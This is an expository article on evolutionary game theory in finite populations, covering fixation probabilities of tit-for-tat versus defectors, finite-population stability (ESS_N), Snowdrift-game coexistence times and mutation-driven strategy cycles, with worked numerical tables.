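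The effect of selection intensity depends on population size. Nowak and colleagues found that in small populations N·ρ is below 1 at every intensity, in somewhat larger ones it is above 1 at every intensity, and in still larger ones it is above 1 only when selection is weaker than a certain threshold.

The hump also occurs in games without tit-for-tat. Taylor and colleagues give an example with a = 2.9, b = 1.8, c = 2.2 and d = 2, where the barrier is 2/9. When fitness equals payoff, a lone A player is more likely than a neutral mutant to take over only in populations of 10 to 76. Under weak selection, the same is true in every population larger than 6.

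These upper limits are consistent with the one-third law, which requires N times β times the payoff differences to stay small. At a fixed β, a large enough population violates this requirement. As *Fixation probabilities in populations under demographic fluctuations* notes, the law follows only if one takes the limit of weak selection before the limit of large population size.

### Three tests for a mutant

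Even when selection favors tit-for-tat, a lone tit-for-tat player's lineage usually dies out. In the population of 100 with β = 0.1 and ten rounds, its chance of taking over is more than four times the neutral one, but it still dies out 96 times in 100. At β = 0.001, where the one-third law applies, its chance is 1.2 percent, and it dies out 99 times in 100.

*Cooperate with thy neighbour?* (Taylor and Day, 2004), a commentary on the paper by Nowak and colleagues, gives another example with 80 individuals and a barrier of one eighth. The lone tit-for-tat player has a chance of just under 2.5 percent of becoming the ancestor of the whole population, almost twice that of any particular defector. The 79 defectors together have a chance of just over 97.5 percent.

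Earlier sections introduced three tests of a mutant's success, and a strategy may pass one while failing another.

**Invasion** means that a single mutant earns more than the residents. A lone defector can invade cooperators in the single-round Prisoner's Dilemma. A lone tit-for-tat player can never invade defectors, because it earns n − 1 while they earn at least n. A mutant that can invade doesn't necessarily have a good chance of taking over. Taylor and colleagues describe a game with a = 1.9, b = 1.1, c = 2 and d = 1, in which fitness again equals payoff. A lone B player earns more than the A players around it, but in populations of 650 or more its fixation probability is below 1/N, because selection turns against B once it makes up about half of the population.

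**Replacement.** The mutant's fixation probability exceeds 1/N. Tit-for-tat passes in the population of 100 with ten rounds, even though it fails the invasion test.

**Comparison with the reverse.** A lone A player is more likely to take over a population of B players than a lone B player is to take over a population of A players. Under weak selection, this requires

N(a + b − c − d) > 2(a − d)

and in a large population a + b > c + d, which means that the barrier is below one half. With four rounds, tit-for-tat passes in populations of six or more, but passes the replacement test only from ten. In a population of eight, both types are therefore less likely to take over than a neutral mutant, and tit-for-tat has the better chance of the two.

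Economists call a strategy risk-dominant if its barrier is below one half, which makes it the better choice for someone who thinks the partner is equally likely to play A or B. Ohtsuki and colleagues express the one-third law in the same terms: A has a better-than-neutral chance if it is the better choice for someone who thinks the partner will play A with probability one third. They also relate the comparison to older work in economics, where populations whose members mostly choose the best reply, with occasional mistakes, end up playing the risk-dominant strategy most of the time.

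In a large population under weak selection, the barrier alone decides both the replacement test and the comparison. Traulsen and Hauert list the four possible cases, which correspond to these numbers of rounds in the tit-for-tat game:

| Average rounds | Barrier | Tit-for-tat replacing defectors | Defector replacing tit-for-tat | More likely to take over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 3 | Below 1/3 | Better than neutral | Worse than neutral | Tit-for-tat |
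| 2.5 to 3 | 1/3 to 1/2 | Worse than neutral | Worse than neutral | Tit-for-tat |
| 2.25 to 2.5 | 1/2 to 2/3 | Worse than neutral | Worse than neutral | Defector |
| 2 to 2.25 | Above 2/3 | Worse than neutral | Better than neutral | Defector |

In the two middle rows, selection protects whichever strategy is already established.

When mutations are rare, Traulsen and Hauert explain, a population spends more time in the state that is easier to enter than to leave. With ten rounds, N = 100 and β = 0.001, a lone tit-for-tat player takes over 1.22 percent of the time and a lone defector 0.59 percent of the time. At β = 0.1 and N = 1,000, a lone tit-for-tat player is less likely to take over than a neutral mutant (N·ρ = 0.81), but a lone defector is so unlikely to take over that it would never happen in practice. If tit-for-tat mutants appear at a rate of 0.0001 per birth, such a population takes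 about 12,000 generations on average to start cooperating.

Nowak (2006), in the textbook chapter *Games in Finite Populations*, stresses that the risk-dominant strategy can have the smaller fixation probability outside the regime of weak selection and large populations. Much of this depends on the fitness rule. Under the exponential rule, the ratio of the two fixation probabilities is exp[β·L(N − 1)], and the sign of L(N − 1) doesn't depend on β, so selection intensity can change the size of the ratio but not which strategy has the larger fixation probability.

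Researchers still use both tests. *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (2026) uses "absolute measure of success" for comparing a strategy's fixation probability with 1/N, and "relative measure" for comparing it with the opposing strategy's fixation probability.

### Evolutionary stability in a finite population

Maynard Smith and Price introduced the concept of an evolutionarily stable strategy, one that no rare mutant can invade once everyone plays it. In an infinite population, B is evolutionarily stable against A if d > b, or if d = b and c > a. Always-defect is evolutionarily stable against tit-for-tat, since d = n is greater than b = n − 1. Yet in a finite population, tit-for-tat can be several times as likely as a neutral mutant to replace always-defect, so the definition does not rule out every way selection can work against a resident strategy.

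Nowak and colleagues therefore proposed a definition for a population of N individuals, which they write ESS_N. Strategy B is ESS_N if a lone A player among B players has lower fitness than they do, and if A's fixation probability is below 1/N. For weak selection, the two requirements are

b(N − 1) < c + d(N − 2)

a(N − 2) + b(2N − 1) < c(N + 1) + d(2N − 4)

With more than two strategies, B must meet both requirements against each of the others. In a population of two, both requirements reduce to b < c. In a large population, they become b < d and an invasion barrier above one third. The traditional definition of evolutionary stability is therefore necessary but not sufficient in large populations, and neither necessary nor sufficient in small ones.

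Nowak and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which both strategies are stable in the traditional sense, with payoffs a = 20, b = 0, c = 17 and d = 1. In populations of up to 12, only B is ESS_N. From 13 to 52 both are, and from 53 on only A is. For A to have a better-than-neutral chance of replacing B, 20(N − 2) must exceed 17(N + 1) + 2N − 4, which means N > 53. At N = 53 the two sides are equal, so B is no longer ESS_N. Exchanging the roles of the two strategies shows that B has a better-than-neutral chance of replacing A only if N is 12 or less. A's barrier is one fourth, so the one-third law correctly predicts that selection favors A replacing B in large populations, but it does not show that this requires a population of more than 50.

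In their other example, B does better than A against either partner, so an infinite population would always end up playing B. In finite populations, only A is ESS_N up to size 17, both strategies are from 18 to 21, and only B is from 22 on. Payoffs of a = 1, b = 28, c = 2 and d = 30 fit these ranges and make A a spiteful strategy. An individual that plays A instead of B loses 1 or 2 points, but its partner loses 27 or 28, which in a small population more than makes up for the individual's own loss.

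With ten rounds and weak selection, always-defect is ESS_N against tit-for-tat only in populations of two or three. Tit-for-tat is ESS_N against always-defect in populations of three or more, but only when always-defect is the only alternative. Unconditional cooperators earn exactly as much among tit-for-tat players as those players do, so selection doesn't keep them out.

An example from Nowak and colleagues shows how badly the traditional definition can fail. In a large population of B players with d > b, they set c to zero and let a grow without limit. A lone A player is still at a disadvantage, but once there are two, both have enormous payoffs and A takes over. The fixation probability is therefore the chance that the number of A players rises before it falls. This is close to one half under weak selection, and b/(b + d) when fitness equals payoff.

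These values assume that a becomes large first, for any given population size. If the payoffs and β stay fixed while N grows, A's fixation probability falls to zero whenever d > b. A strategy that meets the traditional definition therefore does resist replacement in a large enough population, although that population may have to be larger than any real one.

Taylor and Day asked in what sense an evolutionarily stable strategy is the one biologists should expect to observe when mutation and drift are at work, and whether stability in a finite population might be a contradiction in terms. Their doubt is reasonable, because a strategy that is ESS_N can still be replaced by chance, as both cooperators and defectors can in a population of eight playing four rounds. ESS_N means only that selection makes replacement less likely than it would be under drift alone.

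Rivasplata, Rychtár and Sykes (2006), in *Evolutionary Games in Finite Populations*, defended Maynard Smith's conditions instead. They call a strategy stable if, in every sufficiently large population, a fixed number of mutants never grows beyond a small share and eventually declines toward zero. The mutants may temporarily do better than the residents, provided they remain rare. Under this definition, Maynard Smith's conditions are enough if the strategy also has a positive payoff against itself, so always-defect counts as stable against tit-for-tat. However, their model for this result has no randomness, so it leaves out the chance increases in mutant numbers that Nowak and colleagues' argument depends on.

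They also criticized the comparison with 1/N. In a population of seven where fitness equals payoff, with a = 2, b = 2.2, c = 1.8 and d = 2.9, a lone B player's fixation probability is 0.1411, just below the neutral 0.1429. Adding 2 to all four payoffs raises it to 0.1432, just above neutral, without changing the differences between them. Their calculation is right, but the probability changes because the linear fitness rule depends on the level of payoffs, as noted in the first section. Adding 2 is the same as lowering β from 1 to 1/3. The example shows that stronger selection can remove an advantage that weaker selection gives, as it does for tit-for-tat in large populations.

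## The Snowdrift game: cooperators and defectors that coexist

When tit-for-tat meets always-defect over many rounds, each strategy is the best reply to itself, so selection pushes a mixed population toward one end or the other. In the Snowdrift game, cooperation and defection are instead each the best reply to the other. Whichever type is rare does better, so selection opposes the loss of either.

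The name comes from a story told on EvoLudo, a website of interactive tutorials on evolutionary games. Snow blocks a road and traps a driver on each side. If both shovel, they share the work. If only one does, both still get home. If neither does, both are stuck until spring, so a driver who expects the other to stay in the car does better to shovel.

Doebeli and Hauert (2005), in *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game*, give the payoffs in terms of a benefit G and a total cost K, with G greater than K:

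| | meets a cooperator | meets a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator gets | G − K/2 | G − K |
| Defector gets | G | 0 |

Unlike in the donation game, a cooperator also benefits from its own work. If K is between G and 2G, working alone is worse than not working, and the game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma.

In an infinite population, the share of cooperators settles at 1 − K/(2G − K). With G = 3 and K = 1, this is 80 percent. Everyone then earns 2.4 on average, less than the 2.5 they would earn if all cooperated, so the game is still a social dilemma. Animal behavior researchers call the Snowdrift game Hawk-Dove, and economists and political scientists often call it Chicken.

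*Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation* points out that a finite population without mutation is certain to lose one of the two coexisting types eventually, although this may take arbitrarily long.

### How long the mixture lasts

Let A be either type and x its share of a large population. A's payoff minus B's is then

κ(x* − x), where κ = (b − d) + (c − a) and x* = (b − d)/κ

Here x* is the stable mixture, whereas in the last section it was an invasion barrier. A earns more than B when x is below x* and less when x is above it. Under the exponential fitness rule, the number of A players is exp[βκ(x* − x)] times as likely to rise as to fall.

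While both types survive, the number of A players moves from i to i + 1 about as often as it moves back. The time the population spends at i, multiplied by T⁺(i), is therefore about equal to the time it spends at i + 1, multiplied by T⁻(i + 1). Apart from a correction that changes slowly with i, the time spent at each successive count above the mixture thus falls by a factor of exp[βκ(x − x*)].

There are N(1 − x*) counts between the mixture and a population of only A players. Over that distance the exponent grows steadily from 0 to βκ(1 − x*), so its average is half of that. The population therefore spends less time at the upper end than at the mixture by a factor of about e raised to the power

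βNκ(1 − x*)²/2

The same calculation for the lower end gives βNκx*²/2. These two numbers are the heights of the barriers that selection creates around the mixture. The population's average time to cross a barrier grows exponentially with the barrier's height, so the smaller barrier determines how long the mixture lasts.

Since κ(1 − x*) is c − a and κx* is b − d, the heights can also be written as βN(c − a)²/(2κ) and βN(b − d)²/(2κ). B's advantage when nearly everyone else plays A, c − a, protects it from being lost. Mobilia and Assaf (2009), in *Fixation in Evolutionary Games under Non-Vanishing Selection*, found the same exponents for the linear fitness rule when β is well above 1/N and well below 1. In their result, the waiting time grows like √N times the exponential.

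### A thousand individuals

Let A be the defector and take a = 0, b = 1.2, c = 0.1 and d = 1. A defector earns 0.2 more than a cooperator when the partner cooperates, and a cooperator earns 0.1 more than a defector when the partner defects. So κ is 0.3, and the stable mixture is two thirds defectors. The barrier height is βN/15 against losing the defectors and βN/60 against losing the cooperators.

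The table shows approximate results for a population of N = 1,000 that starts at the mixture. Because nobody plays against themselves, the mixture has 670 defectors instead of 667.

| β | Lower barrier, βN/60 | Generations until one type is lost | Chance that defectors remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 630 | 67% |
| 0.01 | 0.17 | 700 | 71% |
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 1,300 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 8.3 | 75,000 | nearly 100% |
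| 1 | 16.7 | 88 million | nearly 100% |

At β = 0.01, the population behaves almost as if there were no game, but at β = 1 it stays near the mixture of cooperators and defectors for longer than most species exist. Doubling β from 0.5 to 1 multiplies the time it stays there by more than a thousand.

The size of the random fluctuations explains the difference. While the population stays near the mixture, the number of defectors varies around its value there with a standard deviation of √(N/(βκ)). At β = 1 this is 58, so losing all 330 cooperators takes a deviation of 5.7 standard deviations. At β = 0.01 the formula gives 577, far more than the 330 cooperators, so selection is too weak to hold the population near the mixture.

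The lower barrier reaches a height of 1 only when N is at least 60/β, which is 60 individuals at β = 1 and 6,000 at β = 0.01.

### Which type is lost

The barrier heights are proportional to x*² and (1 − x*)², so the rarer type in the mixture is more likely to disappear. In the game above, cooperators are the minority, and under strong selection the population almost always ends up with only defectors.

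In the game with G = 3 and K = 1, defectors are the minority. The barrier against losing defectors has height 0.05βN, compared with 0.8βN for cooperators. If β is not too small, this population will therefore end up with only cooperators, although this may take a very long time. In general, cooperators are the majority when K is less than two thirds of G.

If mutation brings back the lost type after cooperators or defectors have taken over, the population can return to a mixture of the two, because the returning type has an advantage while it is rare.

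### Loss through a rare large fluctuation

Physicists describe the mixture as metastable, meaning that it looks permanent until a rare, large fluctuation ends it. *Large Fluctuations and Fixation in Evolutionary Games* (2010) applies the WKB approximation, a method from quantum mechanics, which writes the probability of finding the population at share x as roughly e to the power −N·S(x). The function S is the sum of the logarithms of the odds of a fall against a rise, as in the derivation above. The approximation breaks down near the ends, where only a handful of one type remain, so the calculation uses a separate solution there and joins the two.

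The result includes the factor in front of the exponential, so it gives actual times as well as growth rates. In the test game a = 0.1, b = 0.7, c = 0.6, d = 0.2, it agrees closely with numerical solutions at selection intensities from weak to strong. It doesn't apply when Nβ is well below 1, because the barriers are too low to hold the population.

Because the mixture is metastable, the average time to fixation hardly depends on the starting proportions. A population that starts with enough of both types reaches the mixture long before it loses either. Mobilia and Assaf confirmed this numerically for β of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8.

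Once the population has settled, its chance of losing a type is the same in every generation, so the time until it loses one is exponentially distributed, like the wait for a successful mutant.

When the loss happens, it is quick, because the most likely path from the mixture to the edge is the usual path of recovery run backward. At β = 1 in the example, a few surviving cooperators would need on the order of a hundred generations to grow back to their normal number, so their final collapse takes about that long too, after an average wait of 88 million generations.

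Simpler approximations can miss such events. One common method treats the share of A players as a continuous quantity and replaces the odds at each count with a straight-line approximation around x*. In games where each strategy does best against itself, Mobilia and Assaf found that this method gives exponentially large errors in the fixation probability once β exceeds about 1/√N, or 0.03 for N = 1,000. Small errors in the odds at each count multiply over the hundreds of counts the population must cross. The exponential fitness rule avoids this problem because the logarithm of its odds is exactly a straight line.

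### Selection can shorten or lengthen coexistence

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, stronger selection removes cooperators sooner. In the Snowdrift game, it usually keeps them in the population longer.

*The edge of neutral evolution in social dilemmas* (Cremer, Reichenbach and Frey, 2009) uses the average time until one type is lost to determine whether selection or drift dominates. Measured in generations, this time grows like ln N when selection favors one type throughout, like N when drift dominates, and exponentially with N when selection maintains a mixture. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with 1,000 individuals, half of them cooperators, the average time is about 690 generations without selection and about 50 if defectors have a constant fitness advantage of 0.1.

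They place the boundary between the two regimes in the Prisoner's Dilemma at a population of about 2.5 divided by the fitness advantage. With an advantage of 0.01, drift therefore lets cooperators persist for a time proportional to N in populations of up to about 250. Cooperators can persist for a long time in either game, but they need weak selection in the Prisoner's Dilemma and strong selection in the Snowdrift game.

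*Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations* gives the corresponding times for a single mutant that succeeds in taking over. Here the payoffs and the selection intensity stay fixed while N grows, and time is in steps:

| Game | Conditional fixation time grows like |
|---|---|
| One strategy always earns more | N ln N |
| Each strategy does best against itself | N ln N |
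| The strategies earn the same against one type of partner but not the other | N^(3/2) |
| Neutral | N² |
| Each strategy does best against the other | √N × r^N, with r above 1 |

When each strategy does best against itself, successful takeovers tend to be fast, even though the mutant has to get past an invasion barrier. Selection pushes the population away from the barrier on both sides, so a run that lingers below it usually ends in extinction and isn't counted in the average takeover time. Antal and Scheuring apply this to tit-for-tat and conclude that in populations where selection favors its takeover of always-defect, the takeover is also fast.

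In games with a stable mixture, a takeover can be likely but extremely slow. Antal and Scheuring show that if the barrier against losing B is lower than the barrier against losing A, the fixation probability of a lone A player approaches 1 − d/b in a large population when fitness equals payoff. This is the chance that A survives its first few generations, when its fitness is b and the residents' fitness is d. If A survives, the population settles at the mixture and eventually loses B.

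In one example, a = 1, b = 4, c = 3 and d = 1. In a large population, a single A player has a 75 percent chance of eventually taking over, but each additional individual in the population increases the time this takes by about 22 percent. With 100 individuals, the exponential factor alone is more than 500 million.

*More can be better* finds a related effect, in which a lone mutant's fixation probability begins to rise with population size once the population is large enough. As N grows, the mutant still has about the same chance of surviving its first generations, but the two barriers become more unequal and the population becomes more likely to lose the residents instead of the mutants. The paper notes that this probability means little if the takeover never finishes in practice, but argues that under weaker selection the rise begins only in larger populations, while takeover times remain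 of order N², as under neutral drift.

Strategies can also disappear quickly or slowly when individuals mix hawk and dove behavior in different proportions. In *Emergence of polymorphism in stochastic evolutionary games* (2026), two such strategies coexist for a time that grows exponentially with the population size if one plays hawk more often than the equilibrium and the other less often. If both are on the same side of the equilibrium, one disappears after a time proportional to the population size. With three strategies, the first to disappear is one of the two on the same side.

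### Thirty individuals: slower, faster, slower

Stronger selection can shorten a takeover in the Snowdrift game, despite these exponential times. Altrock and colleagues found an example using the payoffs above, with defectors as the mutants and a population of 30. A neutral takeover takes 870 steps. As β increases from zero, the conditional fixation time first rises, then falls below the neutral value, and then rises again without limit. Half a million simulated runs matched their exact calculation.

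The table gives exact values for their game and divides each takeover into three stages:

| β | Chance that a lone defector takes over | Steps with 1–10 defectors | 11–20 | 21–29 | Whole takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3% | 300 | 300 | 270 | 870 |
| 1 | 15.6% | 291 | 381 | 325 | 997 |
| 5 | 67.6% | 72 | 244 | 452 | 768 |
| 10 | 90.0% | 29 | 189 | 700 | 918 |
| 20 | 99.0% | 15 | 260 | 2,359 | 2,634 |

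The first rise occurs because the payoff lead shrinks as the defectors spread, which also causes the slowdown in the Prisoner's Dilemma. At β = 1, this effect adds 15 percent to the takeover time.

At β = 5, selection moves the defectors through the first ten counts in 72 steps instead of 300. Selection also slows the population near the end, but the barrier there is still low, so the time saved early exceeds the time lost later.

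By β = 20, the early stage takes almost no time, and the population spends nearly all of the takeover near the mixture before the last cooperators disappear. Increasing β further only raises the barrier.

The speedup depends on the small population. In a population of 30, selection favors defectors until there are 23 of them, which is 78 percent of the population instead of two thirds, again because nobody plays against themselves. This lowers the last barrier to about 0.2β, from 0.5β in the large-population formula.

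In still smaller populations, the barrier disappears. With these payoffs and 12 individuals or fewer, defectors earn more than cooperators however many cooperators there are, so the Snowdrift game works like a Prisoner's Dilemma. Altrock and colleagues note that this happens whenever the mixture would be less than one individual away from all cooperators or all defectors.

Antal and Scheuring had already found that takeovers in coexistence games could be faster than neutral ones in small populations. With b = 4, c = 3 and d = 1, this happens when a is close to 3, because the residents then have little advantage once they are rare. They also tested about 50,000 sets of random payoffs for every population size from 2 to 100. Takeovers were never faster than neutral when a lone A player and a lone B player were each more likely than a neutral mutant to take over. They state this as a conjecture.

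The game with 30 individuals is consistent with the conjecture. At β = 5, a lone defector has a 68 percent chance of taking over, but a lone cooperator's chance is less than three in a million, compared with 3.3 percent under neutral drift.

Altrock and colleagues scanned a range of payoffs at three population sizes and found that the double reversal occurs for more games in larger populations. But as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the range of β over which the initial slowdown occurs shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

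## Three strategies with recurring mutation

A takeover is only temporary if mutation keeps reintroducing lost strategies. The long-run frequency of cooperation therefore depends on how often each strategy takes over and how long it then lasts. If mutation is rare, fixation probabilities are enough to calculate this frequency.

### The rare-mutation method

Fudenberg and Imhof (2006), in *Imitation processes with small mutations*, justify a widely used shortcut. If mutations are rare enough, each mutant type either dies out or takes over before the next mutant appears, so the population nearly always consists of a single strategy. The population can then be modeled as jumping between uniform states, one for each strategy.

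The chance of a jump from "everyone plays 1" to "everyone plays 2" is the chance that a 2 player appears by mutation, multiplied by its fixation probability among 1 players. Calculating this for every pair of strategies gives a table of jump rates. In the long run, the population must enter each uniform state as often as it leaves, which determines the share of time it spends in each.

With two strategies and equal mutation rates in both directions, A's share of the time is

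ρ_A / (ρ_A + ρ_B)

where ρ_A is the fixation probability of a lone A player among B players, and ρ_B that of a lone B player among A players. In the donation game with N = 100, G = 3, K = 1 and β = 0.01, these are 0.57 percent for a cooperator and 1.59 percent for a defector. Cooperators therefore hold the population 26.5 percent of the time. With one mutation in every 10,000 births, each period of cooperation lasts about 6,300 generations on average, and each period of defection about 17,400.

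The cooperators' share under the exponential fitness rule is 1/(1 + exp(β[(N − 1)K + G])), which is 47.5 percent at β = 0.001 and about 0.004 percent at β = 0.1. Selection opposes cooperation in all three cases, but under weak selection the population still cooperates nearly half the time.

With three strategies, write ρ₁₂ for the chance that a single 2 player takes over a population of 1 players, and so on. If all mutations are equally likely, the time spent in state 1 is proportional to

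ρ₂₁ρ₃₁ + ρ₂₁ρ₃₂ + ρ₃₁ρ₂₃

Each product corresponds to one way for the other two states to lead into state 1. Both can lead there directly, state 3 can lead there through state 2, or state 2 can lead there through state 3. Exchanging the state numbers gives the expressions for the other two states.

The method does not use the probability that a strategy takes over when all three are present. Fudenberg and Imhof show that when the mutation rate is of order μ, the fraction of time with exactly two strategies present is also of order μ, and the fraction with three or more is smaller still. Any two models that agree whenever only two strategies are present therefore have the same long-run strategy shares in the limit of rare mutation.

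### Defection, reciprocity, unconditional cooperation

Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, studied the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with always-defect, tit-for-tat and always-cooperate. Tit-for-tat players pay a small extra cost because they have to keep track of what their partner did. With the payoffs used earlier (5, 3, 1 and 0 per round), ten rounds and an illustrative cost of 0.8 per partner, the totals are:

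| | meets always-defect | meets tit-for-tat | meets always-cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-defect gets | 10 | 14 | 50 |
| Tit-for-tat gets | 8.2 | 29.2 | 29.2 |
| Always-cooperate gets | 0 | 30 | 30 |

Always-defect is the only strategy that is strictly the best reply to itself. Among tit-for-tat players, an unconditional cooperator does slightly better, because everyone cooperates anyway and it avoids the cost of playing tit-for-tat. Among unconditional cooperators, a defector does far better. From the theory of infinite populations, one would expect always-defect to win.

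Imhof and colleagues instead found that a finite population cycles from always-defect to tit-for-tat, then to always-cooperate and back to always-defect. Fixation probabilities for N = 100 and β = 0.01, under the exponential rule, show why it goes in that direction:

| Residents | Mutant | Mutant takes over | Reverse takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-defect | Tit-for-tat | 2.2% | 0.003% |
| Tit-for-tat | Always-cooperate | 1.4% | 0.7% |
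| Always-cooperate | Always-defect | 18% | 0.000005% |

A neutral mutant would take over 1 percent of the time. Tit-for-tat players are at a disadvantage among defectors until they pass an invasion barrier, but their advantage beyond it is large enough to make up for this. Unconditional cooperators then replace tit-for-tat at little more than the neutral rate, because their advantage is only 0.8. This removes the retaliation that kept defectors out.

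Suppose one birth in 10,000 produces a mutant, which is equally likely to play either of the other two strategies. The population then spends about 9,200 generations at a time playing always-defect, 13,800 playing tit-for-tat and 1,100 playing always-cooperate. A full cycle takes about 24,000 generations, nearly all of it spent waiting for a successful mutant.

The shares of time depend strongly on the selection intensity. For N = 100:

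| β | Always-defect | Tit-for-tat | Always-cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.001 | 40.2% | 40.1% | 19.7% |
| 0.01 | 37.5% | 58.0% | 4.5% |
| 0.1 | 78.9% | 19.4% | 1.7% |
| 1 | over 99.99% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

At β = 0.01, the population plays one of the two cooperative strategies more than 60 percent of the time. Cooperation is less common under stronger selection, partly because of the cost of reciprocating. At β = 0.1, an unconditional cooperator's advantage of 0.8 gives it a 7.7 percent chance of replacing tit-for-tat, so tit-for-tat doesn't last. Without the cost, this chance would be the neutral 1 percent, and the population would consist of tit-for-tat players about 81 percent of the time instead of 19. At β = 1, the invasion barrier leaves a tit-for-tat mutant only about a three-in-a-million chance of taking over a population of defectors.

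A larger population has much the same effect as stronger selection. With 1,000 individuals and β = 0.01, the shares are 78 percent always-defect, 21 percent tit-for-tat and 1 percent always-cooperate, almost the same as with 100 individuals and β = 0.1.

Imhof and colleagues' most surprising finding is that the time average can be concentrated entirely on tit-for-tat, although tit-for-tat isn't even a best reply to itself. This can happen, for example, when games are very long. As the number of rounds grows, two tit-for-tat players are enough to take over a population of defectors, so a single one takes over about half the time. A single defector takes over a population of unconditional cooperators almost every time. But the cost of reciprocating stays at 0.8, so a single unconditional cooperator still takes over a tit-for-tat population with a probability of about 1/N, close to the neutral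 rate. The population therefore leaves the other two states quickly and spends most of its time at tit-for-tat. In the limit of many rounds, tit-for-tat's share is about 96 percent for N = 100 and β = 0.01, and 99.6 percent for N = 1,000 and β = 0.001.

A strategy can be common without being stable against every mutant, as long as mutants take longer to replace it than to replace its rivals.

The cycles have no fixed period because each stage lasts until a mutant happens to take over. An infinite population can also cycle, without relying on chance. Toupo, Rand and Strogatz (2015) study the replicator equation for the same three strategies with mutation and a cost of playing tit-for-tat. When mutation goes in only one direction, such as from tit-for-tat to always-cooperate, the shares of the three strategies settle into a regular oscillation for certain mutation rates and costs. All three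 strategies are then present throughout the cycle, whereas in the finite population with rare mutation usually only one is.

Similar cycles occur with many more strategies. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* describes simulations in which cooperation usually breaks down after a neutral mutant, one that does exactly as well as the residents, spreads by drift. A third strategy that the residents would have kept out can then invade. Julián García and Matthijs van Veelen found that such indirect invasions account for more than 80 percent of transitions in populations above 500, and for up to 100 percent in populations of 1,000. In the three-strategy game, always-cooperate is the neutral mutant when reciprocating costs nothing.

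### Which mutations occur

The calculations so far assume that every mutation is equally likely. Fudenberg and Imhof point out that the ratio between mutation rates affects the result even when all mutations are very rare. In the Moran process one mutation is enough to start a takeover, so halving the rate of a mutation halves the rate of the jumps that depend on it. In earlier models in economics, leaving a uniform state takes several mutations at once, so the number of mutations needed decides which state prevails, and a fixed ratio between the rates makes no difference in the limit of rare mutation.

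One example has three strategies, each the best reply to itself. Two players of strategy 1 get 1 each, two of strategy 2 get 2.5 each and two of strategy 3 get 4 each. A player of strategy 2 or 3 who meets a player of strategy 1 gets 0.1. A population of 10 plays strategy 1 for 72 percent of the time, strategy 3 for 22 percent and strategy 2 for 6 percent. A population of 50 plays strategy 3 for 92 percent of the time.

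They then make mutations away from strategy 2 a hundred times rarer, as if its players made fewer mistakes. In the population of 10, this raises strategy 2's share from 6 to 87 percent. In the population of 50, it reaches only 0.4 percent, because strategy 2 so rarely replaces the other two strategies that making it last longer adds little to its share.

Mutation alone can make one type more common than another. *Stationary frequencies and mixing times for neutral drift processes with spatial structure* (2018) proves that without selection, each type's average share in a population of any size equals the fraction of time a single individual would spend as that type if it changed only by mutation. If cooperators mutate into defectors at ten times the rate that defectors mutate into cooperators, the neutral share of cooperators is 1/11, or 9.1 percent. In the donation game at β = 0.01, selection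 lowers this share to 3.5 percent, compared with the earlier 26.5 percent.

García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, asked whether classic results on cooperation hold when some mutations are less likely than others. They re-examined reciprocal strategies in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a game in which people give up some of their own payoff to punish those who don't contribute. In both, other reasonable assumptions about mutation led to less cooperation.

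The three-strategy example is similarly sensitive to mutation rates. At β = 0.01, suppose that defectors produce tit-for-tat mutants at a tenth of the usual rate, perhaps because a conditional rule is harder to invent than an unconditional one. Always-defect's share then rises from 38 to 86 percent and tit-for-tat's falls from 58 to 13 percent, although the payoffs are unchanged. An estimate of how common cooperation should be is therefore only as reliable as the assumed mutation rates, which experiments on payoffs do not measure.

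### How rare is rare?

Fudenberg and Imhof's theorem gives a limit as μ goes to zero with the population size fixed. The fixation times from earlier sections, not the theorem, show how small μ has to be in practice.

In a population of 100, a neutral mutant type takes an average of 518 steps to die out or take over. If a mutant appears once in 10,000 steps, the population is mixed only about 5 percent of the time, so the method is a good approximation. At one mutation in 100 births, several mutant lineages are usually present, and the assumption of a uniform population no longer holds.

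To keep further mutants from appearing during a takeover, μ has to be far below one divided by the number of steps for which the population stays mixed. If selection isn't too weak, and either one strategy always earns more or each is the best reply to itself, a takeover lasts on the order of N ln N steps. In a population of 1,000, μ should then be well below one in 7,000. A neutral takeover lasts about N² steps, so in the same population μ should be well below one in a million.

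In coexistence games, selection keeps the population mixed, and the time until it loses one type grows exponentially with N. The Snowdrift example with 1,000 individuals and β = 1 stayed mixed for about 88 million generations, or 88 billion steps. The rare-mutation method would apply only if mutants arrived much less often than once in that time. At a mutation rate of one in a million, the population would leave a uniform state within a few million steps and then stay near the mixture for the next 88 billion. The method would give the shares of two uniform states in which the population spends almost no time. At β = 0.5 the mixture lasts 75 million steps, so mutants would still have to be very rare.

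Adding more strategies makes this problem harder to avoid, since a single coexisting pair is enough to cause it.

*Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) gives a practical reason why researchers still assume rare mutation. Simulations of repeated games are slow, and they run much faster when the population is uniform most of the time. But the paper also finds that mutation can increase cooperation between players who meet repeatedly, so assuming rare mutation may affect the results.

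### Any mutation rate

For two strategies under weak selection, the long-run share of each can be calculated without assuming that mutation is rare. Each newborn switches to the other strategy with probability μ. In each step, mutation moves the number of A players, i, toward half the population by an average of μ(1 − 2i/N). Selection changes i by an average of β(ui + v) × i(N − i)/N², multiplied by 1 − 2μ because some offspring switch. In the long run, the two effects must balance on average.

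To first order in β, the averages can come from the neutral process, which treats A and B alike. Its long-run distribution is therefore symmetric about one half, and A's average payoff lead is its lead at i = N/2. Working out the balance gives

A's share ≈ 1/2 + β(1 − 2μ)M / [8(1 + 2μ(N − 1))]

where

M = N(a + b − c − d) − 2(a − d)

A is more common than B exactly when M is positive, for any mutation rate below one half. The same condition determines whether a lone A player is more likely to take over a population of B players than a lone B player is to take over a population of A players. In a large population, the risk-dominant strategy is therefore more common.

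The mutation rate changes only how far the shares are from one half. In the donation game with N = 100 and β = 0.001, the cooperators' share is 47.5 percent when mutation is very rare and 49.2 percent at μ = 0.01. Mutation helps cooperators here only by replacing some of the offspring that selection has favored.

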